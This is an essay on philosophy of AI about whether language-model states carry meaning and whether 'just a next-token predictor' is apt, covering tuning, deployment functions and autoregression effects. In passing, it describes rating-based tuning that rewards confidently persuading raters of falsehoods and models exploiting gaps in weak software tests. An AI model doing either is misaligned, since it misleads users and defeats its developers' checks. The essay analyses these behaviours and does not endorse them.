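Coelho Mollo and Millière think post-training offers the clearest support for the second premise, and they illustrate it with a simplified case. After a model has gone through pre-training and instruction tuning, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods, ignoring everything else. Direct preference optimization then uses their choices to make the more accurate answers more probable.

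In the Australian example, suppose that one pattern of activation reflects where the national parliament sits, while another reflects which Australian city people mention most. Both influence the model's answer. The judges prefer "Canberra", so training strengthens the influence of the parliament pattern. That pattern then has its place in the model because it tracks a fact, so tracking that fact is its selected-effect function. If the pattern later misfires and the model answers "Sydney", the model has failed by a standard that its training established.

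The model need not be very accurate for this to hold. An animal that flees from every rustle in the grass is usually wrong about predators, but its alarm system still has the function of detecting them. Likewise, a model that often makes things up could have states with the function of tracking facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière believe that tuning for helpfulness and harmlessness also creates functions that depend on the world, and that instruction tuning alone might. For example, instructions for putting up a shelf are helpful only if the shelf stays up. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim about accuracy to subjects on which the tuning emphasized accuracy.

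Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning should determine whether a model's states mean anything, since models were already impressive without it. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3 set new records on a range of language tasks, even against earlier models that had been fine-tuned. In the 2025 revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how good a system is and whether its states mean anything are separate questions. Many simple animals have states that represent things, and a very impressive system might have none.

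Ordinary products give another reason to think that small changes can matter. The makers of Play-Doh first sold it as a wallpaper cleaner. When children began playing with it, the company added colors and molds and sold it as a toy, so it is now a toy. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) contrasts it with WD-40, which its makers developed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the company has hardly changed the basic product to make it lubricate better. On the paper's view, WD-40 is still a water displacer that happens to lubricate well, because a new use changes a thing's function only when it guides further development.

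They apply this to language models in two steps. A model only does arithmetic, yet nobody calls it a mere number cruncher, because training adjusted its numbers for success at predicting tokens. By the same reasoning, a model that developers then adjust for answering questions or giving advice is more than a token predictor. Such a model is like Play-Doh, while a base model that people merely use to answer questions would be more like WD-40.

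This is a good reply to the objection that fine-tuning is marginal, since adding color to a wallpaper cleaner is marginal too, but it applies more easily to the whole model than to a particular state inside it. Models gain most of their knowledge in pre-training, so most of the states that hold facts probably date from then. Tuning can still give such a state a function by preserving it, if damage to the state would have made the preferred answers less likely. But a few hundred thousand comparisons can't involve every fact a model has stored, and a state gains no function from tuning if none of the comparisons relied on it. A more general mechanism, such as one that favors what reliable sources say over what people say most often, is a better candidate for having such a function because it would affect a large share of the comparisons.

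### What pre-training alone can select

Coelho Mollo and Millière have given pre-training a larger role over time. In their 2023 preprint, they relied mainly on human feedback and then on examples that a user puts in the prompt. They called the case for pre-training alone more speculative and mentioned Othello-GPT in a footnote. Grindrod, responding to that version, took them to agree that a model with only pre-training does not plausibly have the required functions. In the 2025 revision, they give a separate argument for pre-training, with Othello-GPT as the main evidence, though they still call the claim controversial. They also focus more on the functions of particular internal states, whereas the preprint mostly discussed the model's function of stating facts correctly.

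Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training favors states that track situations, because tracking a latent variable, such as the situation that many texts describe, can take fewer parameters than memorizing the texts. In Othello-GPT, states that represent the board spread through the network because they helped it predict legal moves, and changing these states changes the moves it predicts.

The board representation also provides a standard of error separate from prediction accuracy. Suppose the network represents an opponent's disc as its own, but the disc doesn't affect the next move. The network predicts a legal move, so it succeeds as a token predictor, even though its board representation has one square wrong.

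In the revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière use learning from examples in the prompt to support their case for pre-training. They cite an experiment in which a model received a few color names with their numerical color codes and had to give the codes for other names. Success depends on the colors as well as on patterns in text. They suggest that the model works out the task from the examples and then, in effect, optimizes for it during a single run, as some studies have found transformers doing on prediction tasks. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the parameters don't change and whatever the model has learned is gone when the run ends. It is therefore unclear that anything has been selected in the sense that gives hearts their function.

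Grindrod offers a counterexample to this approach. Someone could train a model on an elaborate artificial language whose words refer to nothing, and the model would probably predict that language very well. The training procedure would be the same, so it is hard to see how the procedure could direct a model at the world. But natural selection also works the same way everywhere, and eyes evolve only where there is light. A state's function depends on what made it successful in its actual history. With the artificial language, the first premise fails because the text carries no information about anything outside itself. The example shows that prediction alone is not enough to direct a model at the world, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept.

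A harder problem is that what people write usually matches what is true. A state that leads a model to output "Canberra" lowers the loss because writers say that Canberra is Australia's capital, and they say so because it is. This makes it hard to tell whether training selected the state for tracking the capital or for tracking what writers say. Sandy Island appeared on charts but did not exist, and a state that held its charted position would have lowered the loss on those charts as well as one for a real island. This suggests that training selects for tracking what writers say. Krestnikov's experiments with mathematics problems mostly support the same conclusion, since models lost their preference for correct solutions when the errors followed one consistent rule.

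A standard example in the debate about teleosemantics raises the same question. Frogs snap at flies and also at specks of dirt, so the state in the frog's brain may represent small dark moving things, in which case it is not mistaken about the dirt. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard such worries as misguided if we treat theories of representation as scientific explanations. For language models, though, the question matters in practice, because the answer determines whether repeating a widespread falsehood is a malfunction. The problem doesn't arise in Othello, because the moves determine the board and every move in the training games was legal. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore have good reason to be cautious and limit the argument from pre-training to certain domains.

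### Two models with the same parameters

If functions depend on history, two identical models can have different functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and test their view on a case they call Swamp LLM, in which a developer sets a network's starting parameters at random and they happen to match those of a fully trained model. The name comes from the philosophers' "swampman", a perfect copy of a person that lightning happens to form in a swamp. If the network has 379 billion parameters, like the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, and each parameter takes 16 bits, a match is about as likely as correctly guessing six trillion coin tosses in a row.

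The chance model would answer every question as its trained twin does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that it has referential grounding. None of its states has any causal link to the world, and no training selected them, so nothing makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. If both models say "Sydney" when the right answer is another city, the trained model has made an error, while the chance model has produced a word that a user will find unhelpful. Even brief training would begin to change this.

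Many readers will find that hard to accept, but the oddity comes from an accident that will never happen. Real models with the same parameters are copies of one file and share its history. The more important consequence for researchers who study activations is that every probe and intervention would give the same result on both models. These methods can show that a state carries information and that the model uses it, but to show that the state has a selected-effect function, researchers also need to know how the model was trained. Outsiders know little about how the strongest models were trained.

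In a second case, Lucky Pre-Training, a base model happens to end up with the same parameters as a model that has also gone through post-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the base model's states have only the functions that pre-training gave them, so they lack any function that the other model's states owe to preference tuning. For example, if tuning gave the other model a mechanism for holding back doubtful claims, the base model would hold back the same claims, but a failure to do so would not be a malfunction.

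Developers already do a less fanciful version of this when they mix instructions and worked solutions into the data for base models. If a team removed every page with a factual error before training, the truth would be a better guide to the next token, and a state that tracks the truth would have an advantage over one that tracks popular mistakes. Pre-training on such text would be closer to training on the judges' comparisons than to ordinary pre-training on the web. The name of the training stage therefore matters less than which differences between outputs, or between texts, shaped the model.

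### Raters who reward what sounds true

In the simplified case of tuning for accuracy, the judges can tell which answer is true, but real raters often can't. Suppose, as an invented example, that these raters compare 400 pairs of answers, one true and one false in each pair, and that the true answer sounds more confident in exactly half of the pairs.

| Which answer sounds more confident | Pairs | Raters prefer the true answer | Raters prefer the false answer |
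|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| The false one | 200 | 40 | 160 |

The raters preferred the true answer in 220 of the 400 pairs, or 55%, and the confident one in 340, or 85%. The company wanted accuracy, but its training mostly rewarded confidence. Truth still had a small effect, perhaps because some raters knew some of the answers. A confident answer won 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, so a state that tracked the truth would have helped a little, and training might have kept it partly for that reason.

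If raters had preferred the confident answer 85% of the time whether or not it was true, a state that tracked the truth would have had no advantage in training. On the selected-effects account, this tuning would then not have given the model the function of stating facts correctly, whatever the company had told its raters to do. A model that confidently and falsely answered "Sydney" would be working as its training had shaped it.

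Only real flies can explain why the frog's fly detector spread, because a frog gets no food from swallowing a speck of dirt. By contrast, a model trained on human ratings gets the full reward when it convinces a rater of something false, since the reward depends on the facts only as far as the rater's opinion does.

Post-training methods vary in how closely they resemble the judges' careful comparisons. Grzankowski and colleagues mention training a system to answer questions to users' satisfaction or in an agreeable tone, and neither requires the answers to be true. The preference pairs for Olmo 3 favored a strong model's answers over a weak model's. The strong model was probably right more often, so the training would have favored true answers to some extent, but it would also have favored every other trait that distinguished the strong model's answers. Reinforcement learning on checked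 answers better supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's view. A confident tone has no effect on a program that compares a result with the correct number, although a model may still learn to exploit gaps in weaker checks, such as a set of software tests.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects to the idea that tuning could ground a language model, even with perfect judges. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining organisms without language, whose states evolved for things like feeding and fleeing. But language models are selected for linguistic adequacy, and their history of selection "borrows its world-connection from human raters". In Cojocariu's view, grounding is something organisms achieve by encountering a world that matters to them.

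Selection through human judgment doesn't seem to be enough to support this conclusion. For centuries, shepherds have bred the dogs they judged to be good at herding, but a sheepdog's sense of where the flock is going is still about the sheep. The shepherds could see whether the sheep had ended up in the pen, so their judgment depended on how well the dogs had actually herded. Raters play a similar role when they can check a model's answers.

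The comparison is also weaker because a language model receives only text, whereas a sheepdog can see the sheep. In a Brains Blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that train on images, language, the robot's posture and records of its actions. Some of these models' states persist because they help the robot change the world in the intended way. This partly answers the objection for robots but not for chatbots. They also argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. If engineers attach a finished language model to a robot and never train it on the results of the robot's actions, its states gain no new functions.

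A reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, raised the opposite worry that the theory includes too much. People also tune simple temperature controllers for machines and judge whether the tuning has succeeded. If selection for guiding successful behavior is enough for representation, the controllers' internal states seem to represent things too. Defenders of teleosemantics could accept this, since they already attribute representations to single neurons. But then we learn rather little about a model by calling a false answer its own error, and we certainly can't conclude that it deserves blame.

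### Functions that come from use

Training history is only one possible source of a model's function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that some philosophers derive any artifact's function from what its designers intended, and others from what its users do with it.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that an AI system's functions be determined by the purposes of its designers, deployers and users instead of by its history. On this account, a system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it for that purpose. A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has that function, even if its developers trained it only to predict tokens.

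It is harder to see how people's purposes could give functions to the parts of a network that nobody designed. According to its abstract, *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (Hurshman, 2024) argues that they can't, because engineers don't know what the components of an opaque network do and so can't intend them to do it.

A component of a network has a deployment function if it contributes to what people use the whole system for, whether or not anyone knows that the component exists. The abstract's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans could not have known this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals have the function of forming these structures because doing so contributes to that goal. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024)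 also assigns functions to the components of deep networks by what they contribute to the whole, and it treats discovering those contributions as a task for researchers.

Unlike a causal-role function, this kind of function is something the system is supposed to perform. If a component that normally tracks capitals stops doing so, and the chatbot gives wrong answers as a result, the component has malfunctioned and misrepresented the facts. The two accounts differ on whether a false answer is a malfunction.

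| Case | Function from training history | Function from deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A school uses a base model to answer factual questions | Only if pre-training selected states for tracking those facts | Yes |
| Tuning favored confident answers, and a company sells the model as a reference tool | Hardly, if truth had little effect on the tuning | Yes |
| Tuning favored true answers, and a novelist uses the model for invented history | Yes, in the states that track the facts | No |
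| A model with parameters that arose by chance answers factual questions for users | No | Yes |

According to the abstract, deployment functions also fit what interpretability researchers want to know. They look for representations to predict failures and build better models, so they care about how a component affects the tasks that people use the model for now. This is often true, but when a model's current use differs from what it was trained to do, its training history can be the explanation that researchers need. To understand why a reference tool gives confident answers without good grounds, it helps to know that raters rewarded confident answers. A researcher who considered only the tool's present purpose could find the faulty component without learning why training had made it that way.

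Deployment functions also change with the people who use the model. If a student and a novelist receive the same sentence from the same model, it may be an error only for the student. The account therefore comes close to treating a false answer as a continuation that the user dislikes, though it adds that some part of the model failed to make its contribution. On this account, lubricating is also one of WD-40's deployment functions because people use it to lubricate hinges, although Grzankowski and colleagues deny that it is a lubricant.

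The biggest problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière would be that what a model's states mean would again depend partly on human purposes, whereas they wanted an account of meaning that doesn't depend on human interpreters. The abstract's author could reply that people decide only what the system is for, and that researchers still have to discover which component carries which information and how that helps the system serve its purpose.

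### Functions that belong to the words

A model's words might also have functions of their own. If an ant crawling over sand happens to trace the words "Canberra is the capital", it has said nothing. Grindrod argues that a language model differs from the ant because its words come from a language people already use, and that the model can use them meaningfully even if nothing inside it has a world-involving function.

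Grindrod draws on Millikan's account of language, in which words and grammatical forms survive because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. Statements, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. A statement can have this function whatever is going on in the speaker's mind, because the function comes from earlier uses. A model trained on an enormous record of such uses learns the conditions in which people repeat a word, so the word's function helps to explain why the model produces it. The function explains nothing in the ant's case, and Grindrod thinks the same is true of a simple program that chooses each word based only on the word before it.

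Gareth Evans's theory of names leads to a similar result. Some people add information to the practice of using a name because they deal with the person or place directly, while others only draw on what those people have passed on. We can all refer to Aristotle, though nobody alive has met him. On this view, language models always refer to things in this way, so when they refer to Canberra, they depend on people who have been there.

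This account explains why "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false when a model writes it. The sentence means the same thing as when a person writes it, and it fails to do what statements are for. But the model has not necessarily failed, just as a photocopier that reproduces the sentence puts a false statement on paper while working perfectly. Grindrod asked whether the outputs mean anything, and his answer can be right even if no model has the function of telling the truth.

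Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that words can inherit reference from earlier users but thinks most accounts oversimplify reference by treating it as a link between one word and one thing. In practice, we judge whether someone is referring to Paris by a combination of abilities, such as telling the French city from Paris, Texas, accepting corrections and keeping to the same topic. Rhee calls this pattern a referential profile. People's profiles also draw on perception and memory, while a model's come only from language, so any reference a model has is derivative. Training turns the relations among words into relations among numbers, spread over many parameters and activations.

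If Rhee is right, there may be no single state whose function is to track the capital of Australia. Training could instead have selected a large set of overlapping states, each of which also helps with other subjects. A false answer might then come from how these states combined in one context, not from an error in any one of them. A profile still needs some account of when it has gone wrong. Rhee mentions correction and other norms of human discourse, so part of the standard lies outside the model.

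In the Brains Blog post, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who wrote *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the related possibility that models' states may represent things that don't match human concepts. People wrote the text the models were trained on, but the models have an unusual training history. A state that seems to track capitals might track something like "the city that official documents treat as the center of government". This would usually give the same answers, but it would differ for a country whose government sits outside its capital, so the errors would not be the ones we would expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask whether neural networks need their own theory of meaning, instead of one that philosophers developed for animals.

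They also leave open which part of a larger system has the functions. Many assistants now combine a language model with search, memory and other tools. Suppose the search tool returns a relevant web page that names Sydney as Australia's capital, and the model summarizes the page correctly. The assistant has still told the user something false. If there is an error beyond the one on the web page, it belongs to the assistant as a whole, but the assistant may never have been trained as a whole, and so may have no history that could give it a selected-effect function.

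## What is right and wrong in "just a next-token predictor"

People who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" may be making any of three claims. The training claim is that developers trained the model to predict the next token. The output claim is that each run of the network produces only probabilities for the next token. The limits claim is that the model therefore can't do something important, such as reason or understand.

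The training claim is true of base models, but for assistants it leaves out the later stages of training. The output claim is true of both, although "prediction" fits less well after reinforcement learning. The phrase usually gets its force from the limits claim, which does not follow from the other two.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use the mocking label "Justaism" for arguments that dismiss models in this way. They object that people who argue this way often don't say which capacity is missing. Unlike the claim that a model can't decode an unfamiliar cipher, the claim that it lacks "genuine cognition" can't be tested until someone explains what would count. This criticism does not apply to researchers who report a specific weakness or offer a theory of meaning that models fail to satisfy.

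### Why the limits do not follow

The output claim describes a format that rules out very little. Since the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, any distribution over texts has a next-token predictor that produces it exactly. Suppose a mathematician answers questions by letter. A program whose probabilities for the next word always matched hers, given the words so far, would write letters as good as hers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, from a statistical perspective, the autocomplete view of language models is no more significant than the fact that people speak one word at a time.

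They add that this ignores the limit on how much computation a real network can do per token. Because of that limit, a model may need to write down the coin's position after each swap in the shell game. But the limit comes from the network's size and design, and a model can partly get around it by writing more tokens.

The training claim doesn't support the limits claim either, because an objective determines which outputs training favors, not how the network produces them. Hussain and colleagues argue that if a simple objective could produce only a simple system, people would be "just next-child producers", since natural selection favored whatever left more descendants. Othello-GPT is a closer counterexample, because its developers trained it only to predict the next move, yet it formed a representation of the board and used it to choose moves.

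A particular model may still be unable to reason about a particular subject. We have to test the model to find out, because we can't infer the answer from its training objective or the format of its output.

### Shanahan's position

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) is one of the best-known papers that critics cite for the "just" view. Shanahan imagines giving a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and getting the reply "Neil Armstrong". In his view, the user has really asked which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in the public body of English text, rather than who first walked on the Moon. The model performs the same operation when it continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" or sends Frodo Baggins back to the Shire, even though the three continuations concern a real event, a nursery rhyme and a fictional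 world.

Shanahan separates this "bare-bones" model from the system built around it. To make a question-answering program, for example, a developer can put a sample conversation before the user's question, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation. Shanahan accepts that the bare-bones model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but not that it has beliefs.

He also considers the reply that training might have produced internal mechanisms that deserve words like "belief". He answers that no such mechanism can in itself be sensitive to whether the predicted words are true, because the model has no access to the reality they describe. This is right if being sensitive to the truth means being able to check the words against that reality. But if it means that the model's internal states vary with the facts in a way that affects its output, the claim is too strong, at least where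 the text determines the facts, as a list of Othello moves determines the position on the board.

Many readers took Shanahan's "Talking About Large Language Models" to be reductionist, and Grzankowski and colleagues quote it as an explicit statement of the view they reject. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies holding that view. He had written that many tasks that demand intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and he now thinks "cast as" would have been better. He is asking when it is appropriate to use a word such as "belief". We first learn to use it for people, who find something out and then change what they say and do. A simple chatbot can't find things out in this way, for example by walking over to a pot to see whether it is full of water.

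Shanahan thinks we need fewer caveats when we speak of a system's beliefs as it gains the ability to process images, search the web, run programs or control a robot. He combines the output claim with advice about language, which he applies to whole systems. On his view, agents that run a program, read the error message and correct their work need far fewer caveats than a simple chatbot.

Calling a model a "stochastic parrot", a term Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021, is different from calling it a next-token predictor. As Grzankowski and colleagues explain, the parrot charge is that a model produces strings people can interpret but has no knowledge of what they mean. A mechanism could in principle predict words by using their meanings, and a real parrot mimics sounds without predicting words. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes Bender and colleagues'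 description of "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, and concludes that current models are surely more than that.

The parrot charge also includes a claim about mechanism, that a model stitches together sequences it observed in training. Experiments can test this claim. Othello-GPT almost never made an illegal move in games with an opening that its developers had removed from the training data, which is hard to explain as stitching together observed sequences.

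### Base models and assistants

The journalist Kelsey Piper argues that the phrase "just a next-token predictor" describes an early stage of training and misleads people about the products they use. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), she prompted the base version of GPT-2 with "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with invented history about a president who resigned under fire and was elected to Congress in 1887, rather than answering. When Piper added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 continued with prose about a Mrs. Taylor. Claude followed the instruction and wrote a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president that year.

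This clearly shows that a base model continues a text, whereas an assistant answers it. It doesn't support Piper's further conclusion that almost all of AI systems' intelligent behavior comes from the work done after pre-training, because Claude differs from GPT-2 in size and training data as well as in post-training. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Piper accepts that it is a very weak text predictor.

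Comparing a strong base model with the assistant made from it isolates the effect of post-training. Such comparisons suggest that pre-training supplies a great deal of the assistant's ability. When Luo and colleagues tested models on the results of neuroscience studies, the base models did slightly better than the versions tuned for conversation. Even so, Hussain and colleagues consider it wrong to say that developers train current models only to predict the next token.

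A reader objected below Piper's article that language models are next-token predictors at every stage. In the reader's view, tuning shifts the distribution of predictions, and nearly all the information is already in the base model. This is compatible with much of what Piper says, because the reader defends the output claim, while she mainly attacks the training claim. Grzankowski and colleagues' Play-Doh argument also concerns what the model is *for* after tuning, which the format of its output doesn't settle.

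Piper points out that an assistant can write deliberately surprising text on request, and treats this as a sign that prediction is something the model can use rather than what the model is. The example is weaker than it looks, because surprising words are likely to follow a request for them. A good enough predictor of conversations would also produce them.

Her examples of agents at work are better evidence against the limits claim. Claude found and installed GPT-2 for her within five minutes. In another window, it was modifying a video game, and when the game crashed, it read a screenshot of the error message and fixed the problem. These tasks show that a system whose network outputs next-token probabilities can act on new information and correct a fault, though they don't settle whether Claude understands anything.

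### What the description fails to explain

Calling a model a next-token predictor can be accurate and still explain very little. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one system trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. The first can name who pitched a no-hitter (a game in which the other team gets no hits) in the 1970s, but is little help with whisking an egg. Both systems predict the next token, so that fact can't explain the difference between them.

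A defender of the "just" view could reply that the training text explains the difference, since one system learned to predict baseball writing and the other recipes. This is a good answer, but it relies on more than the objective. It is also incomplete. The baseball system's ability to compare two pitchers whom no writer has compared depends on its internal organization, including which facts it has stored and how it combines them.

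Grzankowski and colleagues compare the "just" view with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams and Richard Dawkins made famous. On that view, natural selection acts only on genes. One difficulty is that some genetic elements spread by making extra copies of themselves even when this disrupts the rest of the genome, while selection also favors genomes whose parts work together. A biologist who considered only competition between genes would miss half of this conflict. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose success or failure in the world determines which replicators survive.

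The comparison likens tokens to genes, and sentences and paragraphs to organisms. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that a language model is a next-token predictor and also a device that maps networks of relations among tokens. The parallel is loose, because training preserves parameters and doesn't copy the model's output tokens from one step to the next. The main lesson still holds, which is that someone can know every step by which a machine assembles a paragraph without knowing why the paragraph answers the question.

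### The comparison with evolution

In February 2026, Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten to the commenters who had told Piper that post-training only adds layers to a machine that predicts tokens. He argued that they confuse different levels of optimization, and that people have the same levels.

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What set up the learning | Evolution, which favored survival and reproduction | Companies seeking profit |
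| How the learning works | The brain predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections | Training adjusts parameters to predict the next token |
| What the learning produces | Knowledge of the world, and methods such as carrying the one | Probably a world model, and methods for particular tasks |
| How the parts carry it out | Strange geometric codes, such as doughnut-shaped patterns for tracking location | Strange geometric codes, such as those in the line-break study |

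According to Alexander, a child learns to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But a person working on a sum is not predicting anyone's words. He thinks the same holds for a language model, which is a predictor at the level of learning but not at the level of doing the sum.

He supports this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that organisms are "adaptation-executers", not fitness maximizers. Animals do things that helped their ancestors reproduce, without working out what would leave the most descendants. A monk can take a vow of celibacy even though his brain evolved because it promoted reproduction. Similarly, a trained network runs circuits that lowered the loss during training, but it need not represent the loss or contain any process aimed at lowering it.

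Alexander admits that the popular comparison between evolution and next-token prediction is slightly off. In his scheme, evolution corresponds to the companies, and next-token prediction corresponds to the brain's own learning. This mistake barely weakens the argument against the limits claim, because evolution is still an example of a simple criterion that produced complicated minds. One example refutes the idea that this can't happen, though it doesn't establish that next-token prediction has produced anything similar.

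The correct version of the comparison assumes that brains learn mainly by predicting. Alexander takes this premise from predictive coding, which he says neuroscientists increasingly regard as a key organizing principle of the brain, though the Wikipedia description he quotes calls it a theory. Hussain and colleagues list predictive theories among the prominent accounts of human cognition but do not treat them as established. The weaker claim, that brains make predictions and learn from their errors, is much safer.

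Prediction alone also seems insufficient. In Alexander's example, knowing about tigers helps a person predict a tiger's leap and the pain of its bite. But predicting a bite accurately doesn't make anyone run away, so something else must make the bite worth avoiding. Ordinary pre-training has no obvious counterpart to this motivation, although later training with rewards does.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

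The two processes also differ in how they work. Grzankowski and colleagues see a deep formal connection between reinforcement learning and evolution, which they explain with a simple learner that chooses responses at random, in proportion to their weights, and adds weight to any response that succeeds. Suppose two responses each start with a weight of 1, and only response A ever succeeds. After one success, A has a weight of 2 and a probability of 2/3. After two successes, its probability is 3/4. If we read the weights as numbers of animals of two types, the same arithmetic describes a population in which only one type reproduces.

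In pre-training, the text supplies the correct token, so the network does not have to try one out and wait for a reward. Training pushes the network toward that token most strongly when it had a low probability. The simple learner, by contrast, almost never chooses a response with a tiny weight, so it almost never gets to reinforce one.

Natural selection can favor only variants that some individuals already carry. Reinforcement learning on checked answers has a similar limitation, since a model may learn nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Gradient descent in pre-training does not need a useful variant to appear first, so the comparison with evolution fits reinforcement learning better than it fits pre-training.

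Hussain and colleagues also note that the environment in which people evolved may have been richer than text from the internet, and that our ancestors had to compete for resources. They accept that such conditions may favor cognition more than next-token prediction does. This is a reason to doubt that next-token prediction will produce the same capacities as evolution, but not to think that a simple objective can produce only simple capacities.

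### What the objective does explain

Knowing a model's training objective can help predict where the model will go wrong. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from the task the model was trained on, predicting the next word of internet text. Autoregression means predicting each token from the earlier ones. They compare the resulting errors to human back pain, which some biologists attribute to walking upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes starting from the training task as computational-level analysis, in which researchers ask what problem a system solves before asking how it solves it.

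McCoy and colleagues predicted that probability would affect a model's answers even in tasks where it should be irrelevant. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output)

If a task has only one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every other answer, and the second should make no difference. A real network's estimates are noisier, so the general frequency of an answer can affect which one the network gives.

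For example, suppose a model has to count a list of 29 letters. Its noisy estimate of the first factor is 0.6 for 29 and 0.4 for 30, but 30 is four times as common in text. The products are then in the ratio of 0.6 to 1.6, so the model gives 30 a probability of 73%, although its evidence from the list favored 29. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 made this mistake in one of the team's examples, where it answered 30 for a list of 30 letters and also for a list of 29.

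To test the prediction, the team needed tasks that were equally hard whether the answer was likely or unlikely. One was decoding a cipher in which each letter stands for the one 13 places earlier in the alphabet. The likely answers were sentences from a news site. The team made less likely ones by replacing some words, and the least likely by shuffling the words of those sentences. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy for the most and least likely answers. The figures for swapping articles come from an expanded version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024).

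| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

GPT-4's mistakes also fit the explanation. It decoded one sentence as saying that people's names "were changed" for security reasons, when the original said they "were chanted". It produced the start of Hamlet's most famous speech when given a sentence about a doctor of humanities in a cipher it could not decode.

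The frequency of the task also affected accuracy. The 13-place shift is common online because people use it to hide spoilers, and it appears over 100 times as often as the 12-place shift. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts and less than 3% on each of the other 22. Anyone following the general rule would find all 25 shifts equally easy. Similarly, GPT-4 did well at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poorly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

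The expanded study covered five models, and the main patterns appeared in most of them. However, Gemini 1.0 could not decode the ciphers at all, and Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts. When counting words, the models were often most accurate at multiples of ten.

These results are strong evidence that the models did not simply apply the rules a person would. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models can't do the tasks. They used basic prompts, and when they asked GPT-4 to reason step by step about the ciphers, its accuracy rose but the patterns remained. They also accept that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, so the effect is not specific to predicting one token at a time. Nobody trained an otherwise identical model with a different objective for comparison. The case for the explanation is that it predicted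 several patterns few people would have thought to look for.

Probability also affects people, who find likely sentences easier to read. McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, but suspect they would be less sensitive to probability than language models are. They think next-word prediction likely plays a role in human cognition, but that people also face many other tasks. This is a weaker premise than Alexander's, though he too expects a system's strengths and weaknesses to depend on what it learned to predict.

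### The same tasks on a reasoning model

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the team repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better than the earlier models on many tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

The effect of task rarity had almost disappeared from the original tests, perhaps because the tests had become too easy, so the team made two of them harder. When all the words to be sorted began with the letter *i*, o1-preview was better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse order. It also did better on the 13-place cipher than on the 12-place one, unless the answer was a very likely sentence.

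The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more hidden reasoning tokens on the second letters. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability might influence the model's reasoning at two points. The model may favor likely text when it generates its reasoning, and it may favor lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer when it chooses between them.

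Nobody seems to have repeated the retest on the much stronger models of 2026, so the size of these effects today is uncertain. A model that can run programs may avoid them by writing a few lines of code to decode the cipher. McCoy and colleagues had already noticed, informally, that a version of GPT-4 with this ability did much better. Still, the retest shows that the effects can survive a large amount of reinforcement learning. The team reasonably concludes that we need to consider every kind of training a model has had, not only the first.

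### Why models state falsehoods

Critics often blame next-token prediction when a model confidently states something false. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors partly to pre-training and partly to how developers score models afterward. In their first example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author. They told it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

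The part about pre-training compares producing true statements with recognizing them. Suppose that half the statements in a test are valid and half are errors chosen at random. We can use a base model as a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

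Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_c is the classifier's error rate, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The term |V|/|E| is small for facts like birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model misclassifies 10% of the test and δ is also small, nearly 20% of what it generates will be wrong.

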